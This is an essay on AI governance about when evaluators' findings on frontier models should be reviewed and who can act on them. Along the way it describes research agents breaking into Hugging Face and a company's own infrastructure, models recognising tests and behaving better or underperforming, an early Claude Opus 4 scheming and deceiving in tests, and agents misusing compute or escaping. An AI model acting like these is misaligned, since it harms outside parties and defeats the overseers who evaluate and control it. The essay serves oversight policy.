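**Training compute.** Before a training run starts, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will need, so an auditor could be ready in time. California and New York already use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models their laws cover.

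On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that some had used considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN wrote that the totals include the later rounds of training as well as the main run (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that the statement does not rule out that the largest models, such as Mythos, used more.

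A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is therefore a poor trigger for audits. An auditor who waited for models to reach it would have missed most of the year's Claude models, including some of those most worth examining. McCandlish also says that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim because companies usually keep their training figures secret.

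Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. The lower threshold would help, but perhaps not for long. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a sixth every year (an assumed rate), a tenfold lower threshold would offset about 15 months of progress (log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years). If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, it would offset less than 8 months.

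A fixed threshold also wouldn't trigger a review when a model gains a tool without any training. A relative trigger would be somewhat better for models that a company keeps training. It could require a new review whenever the computing power spent on a model had grown by, say, a tenth since the last review.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed setting common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its main training run. Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of ability than a count of operations. But Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could become a much better AI researcher with no change in its pretraining loss.

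The low figures for Claude also make hidden training harder to rule out. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work in a database, with the number of chip-hours for every job. Dean and Larsen accept that a determined company could cheat the basic version, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If a company had a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and could hide 6 per cent of them, those 60,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days. That is more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed for training.

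A trigger based on jumps in test scores measures ability directly, however the developer achieved it. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the earlier trend and Claude Opus 4.7 about 1 point above it. The trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of it and Opus 4.7 less than one month. A trigger set at three months ahead of the trend would have fired only for Mythos Preview, which seems right.

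But Model 2 would probably not have set off the same trigger, because it was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, despite being a much better substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Whether a jump appears at all can also depend on the test, since Epoch AI found acceleration on only three of its four measures.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability has a fixed unit, so nobody can say how large a jump is. This is a strong argument against treating three months on an index as an exact quantity. It matters less for a re-audit trigger, which only has to fire at roughly the right times. But the trigger should count the total gain since the last audit. Otherwise, a developer could improve its model in many small steps without ever setting it off.

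Requiring an audit at first internal use would have caught Model 2 before Anthropic's researchers came to depend on it. It would also cover models that are never released to customers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

The rule should apply from the first time a model runs with tools or any network connection, including during a test. OpenAI was testing the prototype when the break-in happened, so a rule that began when employees started using a model for ordinary work could have come too late. A large company may produce such models every week, so most would have to get a short automated check, and only those that do unusually well would get a full review.

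A serious incident is the least useful trigger for preventing harm, since the harm may already have happened. But it can reveal a danger that nobody thought to write into the conditions. It also works as a trigger only once someone detects it, and Anthropic took months to find out that its models had hacked real websites.

A model's first use with tools looks like the best main trigger for reviewing an audit finding. For models already in use, total gains in scores and training compute can serve as a backup trigger. Incidents should prompt a review in any case.

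### The review after the Hugging Face break-in

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how quickly outsiders can respond to an incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research arrived on 29 July for a planned two-day visit, 16 days after the end of the period they were to examine. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and again for 15 and 16 August with a fuller set of records. METR published its report on 26 August, after six days on site.

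The whole investigation took four weeks from the first visit, while METR later spent 12 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic. At twice its former pace, OpenAI would have made about as much progress in those four weeks as it used to make in eight. The equivalent figure in the Anthropic case was 24 weeks.

OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of individual agents, with their unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. The investigators spoke in some depth to nine researchers and could ask for more data. They were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes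 it.

The review covered only 26 June to 13 July, dates OpenAI chose, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another break-in. They also did not examine events after 13 July, when, by OpenAI's account, agents compromised the company's own infrastructure. That episode may have been at least as important for judging whether OpenAI could control its models.

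A contract signed before any incident could avoid this by letting the evaluator follow events from the first warning sign until the company regained control. A company in the middle of a crisis has a strong incentive to define the crisis narrowly, though OpenAI may have had good reasons for its dates, since its own inquiry was still under way.

The speed also had drawbacks. The records were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. The investigators also made mistakes. Until the third visit, they thought a word in the records referred to a phase of a project, when it was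 part of an agent's name.

METR says it could not have done the work in the time available without AI, and a careful human reading might have taken many months. Soon after an incident, a quick report with its weaknesses disclosed is probably the better choice, provided someone re-examines the evidence later. METR called its answers preliminary, which in effect limits how long they stay valid, but it set no date for replacing them.

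The investigation also did not establish which earlier findings the incident had made obsolete. In its May report on four companies, METR had judged that the agents in use in February and March could not make an unauthorised operation hard to shut down. The investigators' seven questions did not include whether this was still true in July. Under the plan of Brundage and colleagues, an incident this serious should have suspended the finding until someone had checked it.

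### Approving changes in advance

Two existing sets of rules deal with products that change after approval, and both try to approve the changes beforehand.

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including software. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its product. For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, including the accuracy a new version must reach, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the program keeps its intended use. A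 significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

The European Union's AI Act treats "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, in a similar way. The company that provides a system must show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and in most cases does this assessment itself. If the system keeps learning after the sale, the resulting changes do not count as a "substantial modification" as long as the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents. An unplanned change does count if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, and the system then needs a new assessment. There is little experience with this rule so far. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

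Both rules suit the stroke program well. It has one purpose, experts agree on how to measure its accuracy, and its maker can predict most of the changes. When nobody can specify a change in advance, both rules require little more than that the company start again, which is sensible if such changes are rare. But a developer whose AI helps to invent new training methods every week would either apply constantly or write a plan vague enough to allow almost anything.

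The plan could instead limit the results of a change. A developer might be allowed to change its model in any way, as long as the model stayed below certain scores on tests of hacking and research ability. This would work for dangers that somebody has thought to test for. It would not have helped with the July break-in, because OpenAI's test was for single agents and would have set no limit on what 1,200 of them could do together.

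Advance approval could still save auditors a lot of time. Developers make many routine changes, such as repairing a filter or retraining a model on newer examples of the same kind, and an auditor could approve these as a group. A new training method, a new kind of tool or a much larger number of agents would need a separate review. A successor that an AI system helps to build should count as a new product under any such scheme, however many parts it shares with the old one.

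General-purpose models such as Claude come under a different part of the European law. Under the Code of Practice, companies should update their safety report on a model when the report's reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. If AI progress became twice as fast, six months would bring as much progress as a year did before.

### When a model recognises the test

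A finding can also be misleading on the day it appears. Test scenarios often look artificial. For example, they may include a company with a made-up name or a secret password left in plain view. A model that detects such signs may behave unusually well or perform below its ability. It can do this without following a plan, because training may have taught it to be on its best behaviour in such situations.

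The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

rate of bad behaviour in tests = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model behaves badly 10 per cent of the time, except in tests it recognises, where it behaves well. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will see bad behaviour in 5 per cent of them. If its successor is just as bad but recognises 95 per cent of the tests, they will see it in only 0.5 per cent, and the new model will look ten times safer. An auditor should therefore record the share of tests that a model recognises as another condition of the finding, and should not carry over a good result to a successor that recognises more.

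In 2025 Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated tester. The 13 per cent is a minimum for how often the model suspected a test, because a model can suspect one without mentioning it.

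By early 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had begun to stop evaluators from reaching conclusions. Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that January and found nothing seriously wrong. But the model commented so often on being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal verdict. Newer models are probably even better at recognising tests.

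Deeper access lets an evaluator check a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test or is holding back, as METR did with GPT-5. With access to the model's inner workings, researchers can also suppress the activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved somewhat worse in some cases, which suggests that recognising the tests had improved its results. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to retrain a model and try versions without safeguards, to estimate the worst it could do. They would run tests where the developer cannot watch, because a developer that knows the questions may train its next model on them.

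The records of ordinary work that embedded evaluators can read may be the most useful evidence, but they may not include rare and dangerous situations before it matters. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Findings that depend on visible reasoning should therefore expire sooner than findings an evaluator can confirm another way.

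## Who acts on an evaluator's finding

Even a correct, up-to-date finding can have no effect. When Apollo Research could not reach a verdict on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic released the model anyway, since no rule required it to wait.

### Four powers

An evaluator can have four kinds of power over a developer:

- **To inform:** it can tell the public, the company's board or a government what it found.
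- **To certify:** it can grant or refuse a certificate that the developer needs, for example to get insurance or win a contract.
- **To delay:** the developer has to wait for the evaluator before going ahead.
- **To stop:** it can forbid a release, a training run or internal use until the developer fixes a problem.

Outside evaluators at the leading AI companies can only report their findings, and sometimes they share control of what the report says. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it drafted the summary, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version.

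No leading developer needs an auditor's certificate to release a model or use it internally, and evaluators can't delay either step. Under Anthropic's safety framework, outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a risk report, but the company doesn't have to wait for their comments before acting.

Only governments come close to having the power to stop AI development. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the developer for refusing. That power does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The SAFE AI Act would let an American regulator limit the pace of development, but it is still a draft.

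### What Anthropic's threshold means

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress". It compares the rate with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
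2. It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

In the policy's example, a company normally triples its computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient each year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year.

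Anthropic revised the threshold in July to settle how it applies when AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI keeps it level, then AI is doubling the pace compared with having no AI. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed in that case, because the trend might just continue. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it means AI could do most of a company's research for years without triggering this part of the rule.

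### Crossed, or about to be

On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, based on her own reading of the public report and the policy. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by 15 July. Both views could be right, since Anthropic had made almost four more months of progress by the time Cotra wrote.

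Zinner traces how Anthropic's position changed in the prospectus for its share sale. In the original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

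A day earlier, Anthropic had said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That assessment is consistent with the declaration, because the policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling. Acting on expectations is sensible, since an acceleration shows up in test scores only after the research has happened.

But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them. Zinner also found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so the declaration reached the public through a document written for investors.

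### What followed, and who decided

The policy commits Anthropic to five things at this threshold:

- finish ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers
- log all critical work on AI development, and use AI to search the logs for threats from people or from AI systems
- test Claude systematically for signs of misalignment, partly by examining its inner workings
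- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for finding them
- publish risk reports on this work, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Some of this was under way before the declaration. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company finished its project on finding ways around its safeguards, after comparing an automated system's results with the outsiders' results on the company's filters against biological weapons. Security looks harder, since Anthropic doubts that isolated networks, one option it has considered, will be feasible within the next one to two years.

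None of the five duties requires Anthropic to slow down, and even the outside review may not be due yet. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold. If only future models cross it, Anthropic could argue that no current model needs the review. It would be better to read the policy as requiring one now, because the company has already accepted that the danger is close enough to act on.

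Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

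Under the policy, Anthropic now promises a delay in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the other, all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, and Anthropic must delay until its own are as good. If even one close competitor lacks strong safeguards, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it might pause in other circumstances, at its own discretion.

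The policy leaves that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, not to METR or any other outsider. The two judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Both bodies need to approve a risk report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' AI would pose similar risks anyway. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote only that "we" had made the determination.

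The trustees could still influence the company, because they generally elect a majority of the board. But under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders get 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters once the company sells its shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. An evaluator who took a worrying finding to the board would therefore be appealing partly to the people who made the original decision.

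Anthropic did more on 30 November than its policy required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that the wait could get longer.

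The pause in releases protects the public from misuse of the new models, but it doesn't stop Anthropic's researchers from using them. The 14-day wait does, though how much it slows progress depends on how often new models arrive. If each model took 60 days to produce the next (an invented figure), adding 14 days to every cycle would slow progress by at most 19 per cent, since 60 ÷ 74 = 0.81. If the cycle shrank to 14 days, the same wait would halve the pace. The wait would therefore work well as a speed limit, because it would slow progress only a little now and much more in an intelligence explosion.

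Two weeks is also about as long as METR had to test Mythos 5.1, so an evaluator could do a light check in that time. But Anthropic sets the length of the wait, and nothing suggests that an evaluator with an unfinished test could extend it.

### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers' policies attach different consequences to their thresholds for automated research. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

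| | Main consequence | Promise to halt development | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security research, logging, alignment tests and outside review | Only in certain competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, "high" level | Stronger security | No | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse their decision |
| OpenAI, "critical" level | A halt | Yes, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
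| Google DeepMind | Stronger security, and an approved safety argument before public release or large-scale internal use | No automatic halt | An internal governance body |

OpenAI's rule is the strictest as written, but it takes effect late because its critical level is far beyond Anthropic's threshold. Google DeepMind's rule is better suited to systems that help build their successors because it requires approval before large-scale internal use, though the company grants that approval itself.

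OpenAI's handling of Astra in August shows how much discretion a written rule can leave a company. The April 2025 framework also called for a halt at the critical level for hacking, but OpenAI restricted work on the model rather than stopping it. That may have been consistent with the framework, since the evidence was preliminary and OpenAI could have written the missing safeguards by then. An outside evaluator had no power to hold OpenAI to the stricter reading.

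California's SB 53 gives these policies some legal force, though developers can still change them.

### Whether publicity is enough

People who would rely on evaluators' power to inform can cite cases where companies fixed problems that outsiders found. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. Anthropic changed the training and released a later version. Anthropic had also found related problems itself, so the fix can't be credited to Apollo alone.

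The American and British government institutes offer clearer examples of developers acting on a finding, although neither institute could have stopped a release. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Testers from both institutes also found a general way around Anthropic's safeguards that year, which led the company to redesign them.

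METR's November finding also reached a wide audience. Scripps News reported it the same day in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), and a British parliamentary committee later demanded the full report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes forecasters revising their predictions and reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

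It is less clear whether METR's finding changed what Anthropic did. The company declared its threshold met five days after METR published, and announced the 14-day wait less than four weeks later. But it had said before METR published that it might soon meet the threshold, and Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September. METR had been working inside the company since August and may have influenced its thinking before publication. The assessment probably made the declaration harder to postpone, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company would have made it anyway.

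The opposing view is that a finding without consequences can help a company carry on, because the company can win praise for letting evaluators in and then continue the work that worried them. This is part of Gyges's complaint that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation in the same article in which he called the situation grim. Anthropic deserved the credit, since the public would otherwise know much less, but the finding did not oblige it to slow its research.

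Investors and customers may not press a company to act on an evaluator's finding either. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who accept that plan may welcome faster development, and customers have no say over a model that the company doesn't release.

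These cases differ largely because companies lose more by acting on some findings than on others. Repairing a security flaw in a day takes few resources and improves the product, so a company hardly needs to be forced. A company that slows its research can lose its lead, and a careless competitor gains from its restraint. Publicity therefore works well for specific faults, but there is no clear case in which an outside finding alone made a leading developer stop its research.

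### Minimum duties when AI does most of the work

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes duties for every leading developer. The proposals came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and the paper's contributors work at organisations in China, North America and elsewhere.

The proposal has two thresholds. A developer reaches one when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up the agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should:

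- understand the details of how its systems are trained and tested that matter for safety, even if AI does the work
- have reliable tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

This test is unusually easy to apply roughly. If output depends only on labour, laying off half the staff would leave 50 per cent of output. Kwa's central estimate in July was that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, so giving up AI would leave 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40 per cent. On that estimate, Anthropic had already passed the threshold. On the lower estimate of 1.6, giving up AI would leave about 63 per cent, so Anthropic had not passed it.

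The other threshold is more extreme. AI agents reach it when they could quickly, for example within a year, improve themselves or other systems until they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never reach this level. Before it does, developers should:

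- quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally
- protect their software well enough to stop both thieves and the AI systems themselves from copying it out of the company.

The duty to tell governments matters most in determining who acts on a finding, because a government could take steps the company would rather avoid. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments continuously evaluate internal models and interview technical staff. They also say governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

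But the proposal by Clymer and colleagues gives no evaluator the power to delay or stop anything. They say its thresholds bind no company and are "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also wrote in 2025 that most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a developer that waited until it reached a threshold would start much too late.

### Whether the power to stop would make companies share less

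The main objection to giving evaluators more power is that companies would tell them less. Anthropic let METR see forecasts, internal test scores and the company's private doubts about its own public report. Anthropic might have shared less if METR could have used the information to halt a training run. Employees might also stop mentioning half-formed worries if a careless remark could delay a colleague's project.

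Aviation offers some support for this. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for pilots to report safety problems, but many pilots distrusted a regulator that could punish them. NASA, which had no such power, took over the scheme the next year.

Giving evaluators the power to stop development could also change what they write. METR found it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold in July. If that finding could have halted development at one of the world's most valuable companies, METR would have faced strong pressure to remove it or wait for stronger evidence.

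The objection to giving METR a veto is strong while METR's access is voluntary. It is weaker if the law compels companies to hand over records, since they could no longer withhold them at will. The objection is only to the evaluator using a veto, so someone else could still hold that power.

The US National Transportation Safety Board already works this way. It investigates crashes and can compel people to provide evidence, but it cannot ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, must reply in writing within 90 days to those addressed to it.

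An AI evaluator could similarly send a serious finding to a regulator, which would have to publicly accept or reject it by a deadline. Ninety days would be too long for a company improving its models at twice the old pace. A two-week deadline would fit Anthropic's new waiting period. The developer could keep the model out of its research until the regulator answered, so the evaluator would cause a short delay but wouldn't have to decide whether to stop the work.
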